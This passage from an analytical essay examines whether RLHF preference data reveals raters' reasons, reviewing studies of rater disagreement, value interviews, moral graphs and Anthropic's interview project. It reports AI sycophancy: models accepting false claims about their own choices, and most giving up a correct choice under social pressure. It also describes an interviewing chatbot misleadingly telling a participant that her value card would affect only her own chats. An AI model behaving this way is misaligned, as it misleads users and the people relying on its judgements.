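However, somebody had to suspect this particular difference before writing E and F. The number of possibilities also grows quickly. With ten considerations that a rater might or might not care about, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, even before accounting for how much each one matters.

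Some differences in what raters value would not show up however many pairs of responses they compared. One rater might believe that dying people should be told the truth because they are owed it, and another because it usually leads to a better death. If the two agreed about every case anyone could show them, their comparisons would never reveal that their reasons differed. That would be a problem for a researcher who wants to know what people value, though a developer who only wants acceptable answers could safely ignore it.

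### What three psychiatrists' explanations added

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied experts' explanations as well as their judgements. They collected 360 answers from four chatbots to invented messages about problems such as psychosis, self-harm and ADHD. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going over the scoring guide and practising. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it, and gave a 45- to 60-minute interview afterwards.

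The psychiatrists agreed poorly, with an overall intraclass correlation of 0.27. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers, and values below 0.40 count as poor. It ranged from 0.09 for "boundaries", or how clearly an answer sets out the chatbot's limits, to 0.30 for active listening. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which is worse than chance. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about those on ADHD.

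| Psychiatrist | Average score | Main concern, according to the interview |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.19 | Whether the answer could hurt someone |
| B | 3.76 | Whether its empathy and practical advice would lead someone to seek help |
| C | 3.64 | Whether it suited the user's culture and stage of life |

The interviews were most informative about boundaries. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. Judging by the scores alone, C might have been careless or misread the scale. In the interview, C reported giving high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Averaging their 4 and 2 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

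The psychiatrists scored each answer, however, and might have agreed more often if they had compared answers in pairs. Alpha can be negative even when raters rank answers in the same order. If one rater gives two answers 4 and 5, and a stricter rater gives them 1 and 2, alpha is about −0.35, although both would pick the same answer in a comparison. The agreement figures therefore don't show how often these psychiatrists would have disagreed in ordinary RLHF.

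Comparisons would probably have hidden C's rule completely. C would have given both answers a 2 for boundaries in about 85% of random pairs from the 360. C would have had to choose between them on other grounds, and the developer would not have learned that both lacked something C considered essential.

The interviews also showed that raters can disagree for reasons that have little to do with their values. B said that raters have to imagine who is receiving the answer, and "I might imagine a different person than you do". Two raters might disagree about the dying mother because one pictures a frail woman of 90 and the other a woman of 50 with children at school.

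Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled rather than a measurement error. The interviews support this well for boundaries, but the case is weaker for the other qualities because each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so nobody knows how often they would have contradicted themselves. The paper also defines 5 as the best score on every quality, but later treats C's averages of more than 4.7 for harm as a sign that C found the answers dangerous. If 5 was the best score, C found them nearly harmless, which would not fit the paper's account of C as consistently the most critical judge.

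### What raters read before they choose

Researchers can also watch how people reach a choice. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recruited 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people judging each pair. Participants had to move the mouse over blurred text to reveal it, which let the researchers record what each person read, in what order and for how long.

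In 54% of trials, people went back to a section they had already left, most often the answer they eventually chose. They skipped more words in the rejected answer than in the chosen one (about 22 against 16 on average), especially near the end. Agreement between people was low, with an alpha of 0.25. Those who re-read a section tended to agree with others more, and those who went back and forth between the two answers tended to agree less.

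Reading with a mouse is slower and less natural than ordinary reading, but the skipping still matters for interpreting comparisons. If answer A opens bluntly and ends with thoughtful advice about saying goodbye, a rater might reject it before reaching the advice. The data would then record that she preferred B to an answer she hadn't finished reading.

A record of how someone read the answers still doesn't show why they chose one. In one trial about flavourings for beef patties, a participant lingered over a claim that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" and then chose the answer that contained it. The participant may have been amused, or just confused.

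The researchers also asked for a reason after each choice, but the options were "More Helpful", "More Accurate", "More Concise", "Less Harmful" and "Other". Ruth and Owen might both have ticked "More Helpful". Even a much more detailed record of each rater's behaviour would not have revealed their disagreement.

### Whether people know their own reasons

Interviews help only if people can report their reasons accurately, and there is good evidence that they often can't. Wu recounts an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position. Instead, they described differences in quality that did not exist. In Wu's own experiment, raters justified chatbot answers they had rejected.

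This is a serious objection to accepting people's explanations without question, but it doesn't make their choices reliable evidence of what they value. If someone picked the stockings because of where they lay, her choice doesn't show what she values in stockings.

A researcher can treat a stated reason as a hypothesis and test it. C's explanation implies that answers without a reminder should get low marks for boundaries. Anyone can check this because Jafari and colleagues released the answers and scores. If Ruth says she cares about the mother's control, a researcher can check whether she chooses E over F. An explanation such as "B seemed kinder" is harder to test because it rules out little.

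In *AI and My Values* (2026), people chatted casually with an AI system, which then estimated their values. In 90-minute interviews, they saw how these estimates compared with their own ratings. Where the two differed, the interviewers asked whether the person had a blind spot or the AI had made a mistake.

*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports results from the same interview method. About 64% of the AI's estimates fell within one point of people's own ratings, and the estimates and ratings had a correlation of 0.58. This suggests that casual conversation carries some information about values, though a one-point margin is lenient on a short scale. Thirteen of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values, but that is evidence of their opinion of AI, not of its accuracy.

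### What agreement and accuracy can hide

When raters disagree, they may be working from different reasons, so disagreement can show a developer where to ask questions. Arzberger and colleagues object that common forms of quality control assume a single true answer. For example, developers may include questions whose answers they already know, or give one item to several people and infer the correct answer from their combined responses. D'Alonzo and colleagues add that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour. A company that kept only raters close to the consensus might well have dropped C and lost C's objection that most answers never mentioned they came from an AI.

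Not every developer filters this way. Anthropic, for example, chose not to select its early workers by agreement. Some quality control is necessary, because random clicks contain no information about values. A team that trains on majority verdicts can also keep the original judgements and study the disagreement later.

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. A developer who relies on this measure may miss serious faults. Wu reversed a random 10% of the choices in Anthropic's data and found that accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Halving the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers required reversing about 16% of the choices for the smaller of two reward models and about 33% for the larger.

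Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug months after the dataset's release, when they inspected the data by hand.

A measure that barely changes when choices are reversed will not show that Ruth and Owen made the same choice for different reasons. The fourth premise is still too broad. Filtering for agreement can remove evidence of people's reasons, while high accuracy only gives developers little cause to look for it.

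### The reply that RLHF is engineering

An engineer could accept this argument and still see no problem with RLHF. Lambert explains that developers use preference data as a "proxy signal" because they can't write down a precise formula for what people want from a chatbot. The data helps them encourage behaviour they want and avoid some failures. On this view, RLHF succeeds if people like the answers, and developers aren't responsible for producing a theory of human values.

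This is a good reply to anyone who expects every RLHF team to do social science. Comparisons can support a company's claim if it says only that raters usually prefer its new model, but it needs a different kind of evidence to say that the model has learned human values.

The raters' reasons can matter to the engineering too. Suppose the user adds that her mother once said she never wanted to hear a prognosis. Ruth would probably reject A now, because she cares about the mother's wishes, but Owen would still choose it. A reward model that has learned only that both picked A has no basis for predicting that they would now disagree. Collecting comparisons on the new prompt would fix this one case, but users will always bring details that no rater has seen.

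Ghafouri and colleagues take the opposite view from the engineer in a position paper, one version of which is titled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026). D'Alonzo and colleagues describe RLHF as a mixture of survey research and content moderation. A survey needs a defined population and a clear idea of what it measures, and they find current practice weak on both. Moderation decides which answers a system may give, and a company must be able to defend those decisions even if it doesn't claim to know anyone's values. After reading OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that companies disclose too little about RLHF for outsiders to evaluate the systems from different points of view.

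### Studying people and sharing control with them

Developers could answer the complaint that they don't study raters by studying them, but research can also be extractive, meaning that it takes information from people and gives them little in return. The participants in the mouse-tracking study gave their consent and received $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, while the software recorded every movement of the mouse. de Langis and colleagues suggest that developers could flag raters as unsure if they re-read repeatedly, and as possibly careless if they read unusually fast. A company that did this would learn more about its raters without giving them any more influence over the chatbot.

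Questions about reasons can be even more intrusive. A rater might describe her father's death for a few dollars and never learn what the company did with the story. She would need at least the protections that research subjects usually have, but researchers don't always recognize when their questions have turned raters into research subjects. Jafari and colleagues describe their project as an evaluation of AI content by professional consultants rather than human subjects research. That description fits the scoring, but the interviews asked the psychiatrists about their own clinical outlook.

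Some researchers would therefore rather share control with participants than study them more closely. *Co-Constructing Alignment* argues that developers should treat users as agents, "not merely sources of data". Its participants sketched controls they would like, including a map of where an answer's material comes from, sliders for trading one value against another and a daily limit on use. They also wanted to be free not to use a chatbot at all. The study didn't add these controls to an actual chatbot, so it shows what people might want to control but can't show whether the controls would work.

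The paper acknowledges that this could burden people. Some participants didn't always want to correct a chatbot, and one had no interest in learning to write better prompts. It recommends that participation stay optional and that developers remain responsible for harm. Control during use also goes to the user, who may not be the person most affected. A slider from "frank" to "gentle" would let the daughter decide how to approach the conversation but would give her mother no more say in it.

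### "Alignment without humans"

Developers can also replace people with models as the source of training signals. Smart and colleagues, whose audit found that most alignment papers treat preferences as values, call this "alignment without humans". They describe papers that replace raters with language models or simulated people because human raters are expensive, slow or unreliable about their own preferences. In their view, this erases people from a project that is supposed to make AI respect what people value. The papers they audited date from 2024 or earlier, but Lambert reports that many more recent projects skip human data, which suggests that the issue has become more pressing.

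Whether AI feedback answers the objection depends on what the AI model replaces. If it applies a company's written standard in place of raters' unexplained choices, the training at least starts from stated reasons. But those reasons are the company's own, and the company learns nothing about how patients or families see the matter by writing them down.

The objection is stronger if the model is meant to stand in for people. A developer could ask a model to choose between A and B as a bereaved daughter would. The model might choose B and give a moving explanation, assembled from patterns in what many people have written. Bereaved daughters might agree with the model, but the developer could find out only by asking some of them, which is the step the model was meant to replace.

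A model's explanation can also be as unreliable as a person's. Wu had 15 models choose between answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Most of the models did better than Wu's human raters, but they had an advantage because their earlier explanation was still in the conversation. When the first reply gave a choice without an explanation, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

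Social pressure had a larger effect. When the experimenter correctly stated a model's choice but pressed it to change that choice, the median model did so in 91% of trials. All 15 models are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may be harder to sway.

In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) criticise the way both human and AI feedback methods pursue helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Replacing the human rater with a model would therefore not answer their criticism.

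Smart and colleagues' charge is too broad if it covers every use of a model as a judge. Nobody learns about human values by paying a person to check that each sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. Using models for such checks could save a company money, which it could spend on long conversations with patients, families and hospice staff about questions like the dying mother's. But a company that uses AI feedback doesn't have to spend its savings that way, and the cost of involving people was one of the reasons for replacing them.

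## Ways of eliciting values by interview and discussion

A long conversation with a bereaved daughter could reveal much more than her choice between two answers. But someone has to turn the conversation into examples, principles or scores before a model can train on it, and that step can still leave out her reasons. Since 2024, several teams have built methods that ask people about their reasons and experience. In the ones described here, a language model conducts the interview, so a small team can question hundreds or thousands of people.

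Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, had already called for more social science in this field in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They pointed out that many plans for alignment depend on asking people questions, and that people's answers suffer from bias, ignorance and inconsistency. They wanted social scientists to test which ways of asking produce good answers. In some experiments, people would play the part of AI systems that did not exist yet, for example by arguing for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Irving and Askell were more concerned with how well people judge than with what people have lived through. Their proposal still suggests a useful test for interviews, which is whether the longer answers they produce are also better.

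### Moral Graph Elicitation

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. Lowe had previously worked on InstructGPT. The method starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria that people use to make choices and that matter to them for more than practical reasons. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open, which is only a practical criterion, and that it is intimate enough for a proper talk, which is a value in this sense.

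The first step is an interview with a chatbot. Participants read a question that someone might ask ChatGPT and type what they think ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If they respond with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. It can also ask about similar choices, a time when they lived by the value, or someone they admire for it. These questions are meant to reveal what participants pay attention to when they choose.

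Suppose the participant is Ruth, the imagined rater who picked the frank answer A, and the question is the one the daughter asked about her dying mother. Ruth types that you should always tell dying people the truth. The chatbot asks what the rule is for, and she replies that people need time to settle things. When it asks for an example from her own life, she describes an uncle whose family didn't tell him he was dying until he was too weak to travel. For weeks he had been asking after a brother he no longer spoke to, and nobody had taken the hint. She says she would now notice whether a dying person had started asking questions, whom they wanted to see, and when they had heard enough for one day.

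Ruth's choice of A over B showed none of this. The interview also suggests a third reply, in which the chatbot first asks the daughter whether her mother has begun to ask questions. Ruth may have formed some of her view while typing, since people can construct preferences in an interview as well as in a comparison. But she can at least check her conclusion against what happened to her uncle.

The chatbot then turns the answers into a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Ruth's might be titled "Time to Settle Things" and list the questions a person has started to ask, the people they want to see, and signs that they have heard enough. Participants can ask for changes. The format is supposed to stop people from agreeing on a word while meaning different things by it. "Honesty", for example, can produce one card about matching claims to the evidence,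 another about avoiding misunderstandings, and a third about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

Many cards overlap, so a language model checks whether each new card expresses the same value as an existing one. If it finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it fits.

In the last step, participants read three short stories written by GPT-4. In each, a fictional person moves from one value to another, and participants answer yes, no or not sure when asked whether that person became wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues use "wiser" to mean that the new value clarifies what was important about the old one, or balances it against something else that matters. If most participants say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second and label it with the context, such as advising someone in distress. The cards and arrows make up the moral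 graph.

The researchers use PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to rank web pages, to find the leading values for each context. A card ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked cards. If some people judge Ruth's card wiser than one called "Tell the Truth", and others judge "Let Her Lead" wiser than Ruth's, both sets of votes raise the rank of "Let Her Lead".

### What the trial with 500 Americans measured

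Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific who matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three questions, which concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used. The median time taken was 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a values card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

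In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants agreed that they felt well represented, where agreement meant answering 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers also ran two online consultations with 300 people each, in which participants submitted short statements and voted on other people's. The moral graph did better than both on every relevant question, so its high score probably doesn't just reflect a habit of agreeing with survey questions. However, the interview may have scored well partly because the chatbot paid close attention to each person, thanked them and repeated their views back.

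The figure measures how people felt about an exercise they had just finished. It doesn't show whether a chatbot trained on the results would answer as they wanted, because the paper does not report on a trained model. It also doesn't show that the cards preserved what people meant, and one published transcript suggests that a card can leave out a participant's main point.

This participant, a Christian, began by writing that abortion is murder because life is sacred to God and the baby has a soul. When the chatbot asked for a personal experience, she recalled thinking she was pregnant in college. She would have had an abortion then, because she was scared and thinking mostly of herself. Her faith had since matured, and she now consulted the Bible and considered how others would feel. The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", was an instruction for ChatGPT to help users follow their religious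 beliefs. It listed "feelings of loyalty and blessing", which she had not mentioned, and left out the baby.

She accepted the card at first, but only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card would affect only ChatGPT's interactions with her. This was misleading, since a moral graph is meant to shape a model that many people share. She repeated that she agreed "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

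Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a success because it moved from an ideological statement to a personal value. In the final graph, a card about a person's own relationship with their faith ranked above hers. But her objection to abortion was about what is owed to the baby, whatever the pregnant girl believes. A method that defines values as things a person attends to in her own choices cannot easily record a claim about what is right for everyone. The same problem might arise with Ruth if she thinks all families owe the dying the truth.

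The researchers also report that 89% of participants thought the graph was fair. Participants saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether their value's position was fair. In an appendix, they describe the same result as people endorsing the winning value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can accept the result of a fair vote and still think the other side is wrong.

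The votes on wisdom have a different weakness. GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom. In one, the narrator pushes through routines in the name of discipline and ends up exhausted, then falls in love with astronomy and finds that curiosity works better. Most readers would probably agree that this person became wiser. But a story about someone who drifts between hobbies and then learns discipline might have persuaded them that the opposite change was a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. An experiment of the kind Irving and Askell wanted could test this by showing one story to half the participants and the other story to the rest.

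Some evidence suggests that the graph can bring out the views of people with relevant experience. In 60 conversations, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among them, and as votes accumulated it rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This evidence covers one value on one question, and the value came up in only 22% of the 60 conversations. The other participants arrived at 19 different values.

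Participants never talked to one another, but 70.3% agreed that they had learned something about other people's values. They read cards and fictional stories, so they couldn't ask a character like Ruth about her uncle or tell her that their own families had done things differently.

### A dialogue that produces a reward model

Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment also produces a working reward model for each person. Blair, Larson and Law (2025) tested it in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*. An earlier version, *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), describes the steps in more detail.

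In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched short clips of a simple computer game in which four agents each owned an orchard and could pick apples or collect garbage. Participants judged whether the blue agent was behaving respectfully and explained their verdicts on a few varied clips in one to three sentences each. They then received a language model's guess about the basis for their decisions, along with other things to consider. For example, they might read that staying in one's own orchard seemed to matter to them, followed by a question about stealing apples or picking up garbage. Participants replied and could revise their first explanations. Finally, they received a question about the clip that the system was least certain how to classify.

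The reward model is another language model that receives the whole conversation, including the person's reasons, and judges whether a new clip is respectful. An ordinary reward model doesn't receive those reasons.

To test it, participants labelled 50 clips after the conversation, and the researchers checked the model's verdicts on 20 of them. They compared the results with those from a version without reflective dialogue and from small neural networks trained on up to 30 labels per person. A second study repeated the procedure with nine people and dilemmas in which a self-driving car must stay on course or swerve. For the first study, the researchers report balanced accuracy, so a model that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

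| | Respect in the orchards | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's 30 labels | 59% | 67% or 79%, depending on the format of the data |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |
| Average time for the dialogue | 16 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Average time to label 50 scenarios | 14 minutes | 12 minutes |

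The first study shows why asking for reasons can help. Blair and colleagues found 12 considerations in what people wrote about respect. One person looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven considerations. Some thought entering a neighbour's orchard was acceptable if the neighbour had trespassed first. Only one pair of participants used the same set, so a model trained on everyone's labels unsurprisingly did no better than chance.

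People agreed more about the car, and there the ordinary networks did better than the dialogue. They also took less of people's time, since 30 labels took about seven minutes at the average speed and the conversation took 18. The researchers call their method efficient because it needs only four to six explained examples, but each example takes much longer than a label. In the orchard study, participants could have labelled nearly 60 clips in the time the dialogue took, and the researchers didn't test networks with that much data.

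The test may also favour the dialogue. Several participants said that the examples and the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect, and they labelled the test clips after this change. According to the 2024 version, the comparison model used only what they had written before reflecting, so it had to predict their later views from their earlier ones. The 2025 paper describes a comparison model with somewhat more information. Blair and colleagues point out that the dialogue also helped in the car study, where people's opinions were more fixed. This is evidence that changing views don't explain the whole gain, though the study had only nine participants and the result was borderline (p = 0.05).

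A better design would have some people label the clips without any dialogue. If their labels matched those of people who had reflected through dialogue, the dialogue would only have helped people express their views. If the labels differed, the system would have changed the values it was supposed to measure, perhaps for the better.

Blair and colleagues did not use their reward models to train an agent, and they did not test the method on chatbot answers.

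### Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 people

Anthropic has conducted far more interviews, but for a different purpose. Its tool, Anthropic Interviewer, is a version of Claude instructed to plan and conduct interviews and help analyse them. Researchers set the goals and edit the list of questions, and Claude adapts its follow-up questions to what each person writes.

In a pilot, Anthropic (2025) interviewed 1,250 professionals about AI at work, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. It recruited them through crowdwork platforms, and they consented to the research and to the public release of their transcripts. The interviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes. In the general sample, 69% mentioned a stigma at work around using AI, which a record of their chats would not have shown. One fact-checker had stayed silent when a colleague said they hated AI.

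The pilot also showed why people's accounts need checking. Among participants, 65% said that AI mainly worked with them, and 35% that it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's records of real conversations with Claude, it worked with users on 47% of tasks and did 49% for them. The participants weren't necessarily wrong about themselves, because the records covered different people, and users may rework Claude's output after a chat ends. In the pilot, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction with the interview at least 5 out of 7, and 97% felt it had captured their thoughts. Given ratings this high, the 89.1% in the moral graph trial looks less remarkable.

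For the main study, Anthropic invited Claude users to an interview during one week in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people took part, across 159 countries and 70 languages. One core question was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Others were whether AI had ever taken a step towards that vision, and how AI's development might go against their values.

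Claude then sorted the interviews into categories. Each person got one main hope, but could have several concerns.

| Most common hopes | Share | Most common concerns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better work | 18.8% | Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help with managing life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Weaker thinking skills | 16.3% |

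Follow-up questions produced some of the most interesting results. Many people began by talking about productivity, then gave a different answer when Claude asked what being more productive would make possible. An office worker in Colombia said AI had made it possible to "cook with my mother instead of finishing tasks". Asking that person to compare two replies about email would not have produced that answer.

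The same follow-up question makes the percentages harder to interpret. Someone who wants to automate email is counted as wanting better work if the interview stops there, and as wanting free time if the next question leads them to mention a parent. Asking people why they want to be productive also invites them to name a more admirable goal. The figures therefore depend partly on how far the interviewer pressed.

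They also depend on the coding rules. Claude counted 27% of people as worried about unreliability when it classified answers to the question about concerns, and 37% when it looked for substantial discussion of the problem anywhere in the interview. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who saw only one could easily mistake it for a simple count. Human coders face similar choices, but Anthropic's case is harder because Claude was classifying people's opinions of AI, including Claude itself.

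### Who agreed to talk to Claude

All participants in the December study already used Claude and had accepted the invitation. Anthropic acknowledges that active users have found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that the interview asked about hopes before concerns.

In a separate survey in late 2025, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans for Anthropic (2026), including many who did not use AI. Of all respondents, 64% were worried about job losses, whereas 22% of the interviewees had raised jobs or the economy. Most of that gap could come from the format, because survey respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms and interviewees had to think of their own. But the format doesn't explain the difference within the survey, where 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job losses, against 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. A study of users will therefore tend to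 understate this worry, however many people it includes.

Only 15% of the Americans in the survey trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used. People who distrust a company may be less willing to confide in its chatbot, and those who do take part may soften their criticism. The pilot report raises the related concern that people knew an AI system was interviewing them about AI. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* (2026), an otherwise enthusiastic account, also lists the company's role as a limitation.

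Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study ever conducted. The two largest earlier projects it found, the USC Shoah Foundation's archive of testimonies from genocide survivors and the World Bank's Voices of the Poor, each involved around 60,000 people. This comparison counts a 15-minute chat about AI and a survivor's testimony as one interview each, although, as The Next Web points out, the depth and stakes of the earlier projects were of a different order.

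### Whether a machine can do qualitative research

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), Penn State researchers who use interviews in their own work, argue in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions* that the tool collects qualitative data without doing qualitative research. They say an interviewer's own life affects which questions she asks, what she notices and what people are willing to tell her. Someone who grew up poor may talk more freely about debt with an interviewer from a similar background. Claude has no such background, but its training may still have given it common stereotypes and assumptions.

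They also say that good interviewers keep asking themselves how their position affects the results, and publish their reflections so that readers can take them into account. For example, when Cotter and colleagues interview students, they consider that the students may be cautious with a professor. They think an AI interviewer cannot do this.

Some of the criticism goes too far. The tool does adapt its questions, although Cotter and colleagues describe it as carrying out fixed instructions, and human interviewers also work from a plan. Shared experience can have drawbacks, because two people from the same background may leave important things unsaid. Some people would also rather confide in a machine. One woman in the December study said that after her mother's death she had no friends or family to confide in, and that Claude had unlimited patience. Her case doesn't show that most people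 would be as open, and she was describing using Claude for support, not the interview. An experiment could randomly assign people to a human or an AI interviewer and compare what they disclose.

The criticism is stronger on what the interviewer can notice. Anthropic acknowledges that a text interview misses tone of voice, facial expression and body language. If Ruth went quiet after mentioning her uncle, a human interviewer might wait or ask whether she wanted to go on, but Claude would receive nothing until she typed again.

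The people who design an AI interviewer can reflect on their assumptions and publish them, even if the software cannot. In the pilot, Anthropic gave the interviewer the researchers' hypotheses about each group of participants, which could have influenced its follow-up questions. Cotter and colleagues report that the company did not specify which prompts or hypotheses it used to generate follow-up questions in the December study. Publishing them would let other researchers judge whether Claude led people towards certain answers.

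### Whether the interviews reached training

Before the December participants agreed to take part, Anthropic told them that it would use their responses for research and might publish them without identifying details. In the invitation's FAQ, it added that it would use the study to improve its models and would treat the data as "Feedback". The label matters because Anthropic's notice on model training lists conversations that users submit as feedback among its training data. Later privacy terms for the interviews explicitly list model training as a possible use. For sessions after 23 March 2026, Anthropic may also combine people's answers with summaries of how they use Claude, and share them with outside researchers or journalists.

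These documents permit Anthropic to train on the interviews but do not report that it has. The company writes that the insights "help shape how we build Claude", but does not describe any resulting change in Claude's training. Most of the uses it describes are further research, including a study of whether Claude improves people's wellbeing over time.

Anthropic has been more specific about another project, in which it examined about 639,000 conversations where people might have sought personal guidance. Its report mentions training data on guidance for two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was half as common in Opus 4.7's relationship guidance as in its predecessor's. The project studied what people typed while using Claude rather than asking them what they valued.

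A company can study people at length and still train its models on something else. One complaint about RLHF is that it reveals nothing about people's reasons, and interviews address this only if those reasons affect the training.

### What reaches the model

Klingefjord and colleagues suggest how this could work for a moral graph. For each prompt, a developer would identify the context, look up the highest-ranked card, and have raters or a language model score answers by how well they follow that card. The developer could then train a reward model on the scores, though each step would lose part of Ruth's view.

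| What the developer keeps | What remains of Ruth's view |
|---|---|
| The transcript | Her uncle, his brother, the hints nobody took, and the rule she started with |
| Her values card | Three things to look for when someone is dying |
| A merged card | Someone else's wording of a similar value |
| A category in a report | One more person who mentioned autonomy |
| Scores | A number for answer A and a number for answer B |

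Ordinary RLHF produces a number like the one in the last row from the start. But here the number comes from a written standard that outsiders can read and the developer can trace to the people who supplied it. If the chatbot started giving blunt answers to frightened families, someone could check whether the card was wrong or the model had misapplied it.

Merging cards is probably the most damaging step for someone like Ruth. Software that compares wording would rate her card as similar to one called "Informed Autonomy", but the second might not mention that a dying person may have heard enough for one day. In the trial, 95% of people felt their merged card represented them well. The transcript about abortion shows how much a participant can object to a card and still submit it.

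Paying participants need not make interviews prohibitively expensive. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, a 15-minute interview costs $3.75, as much as seven or eight comparisons at the 50 cents each in Ghafouri and colleagues' example. Paying 500 people would cost less than $2,000. The moral graph interviews also used about 35,000 tokens per person, which was a noticeable expense in 2024 but is much cheaper now. Anthropic's 80,508 users spent a total of roughly 13,000 to 20,000 hours in interviews, far more than a small team of human interviewers could conduct.

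Comparisons are still much better at covering many situations. Anthropic's early assistant learned from about 162,000 of them, on whatever subjects its workers raised, while the moral graph covered three questions. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that cards will apply beyond the questions that produced them, and participants chose cards from other questions about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). This could mean that the values are widely applicable, or that the cards are too general to distinguish advice about abortion from advice about homework. The second reading is more plausible because the software had picked cards similar to the participant's own.

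Interviews can make up for some of this by showing which comparisons are worth collecting. Using Ruth's account, a developer could write pairs of answers that differ only in whether they ask what the mother already suspects, and have thousands of raters judge them. The developer would then learn how common Ruth's view is, which 20 interviews could not show, and would know in advance what difference the raters were judging.

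The developer would also have to keep Ruth's story about her uncle to trace a score back to her reasons. Anthropic stores the contents of its December interviews for up to five years.
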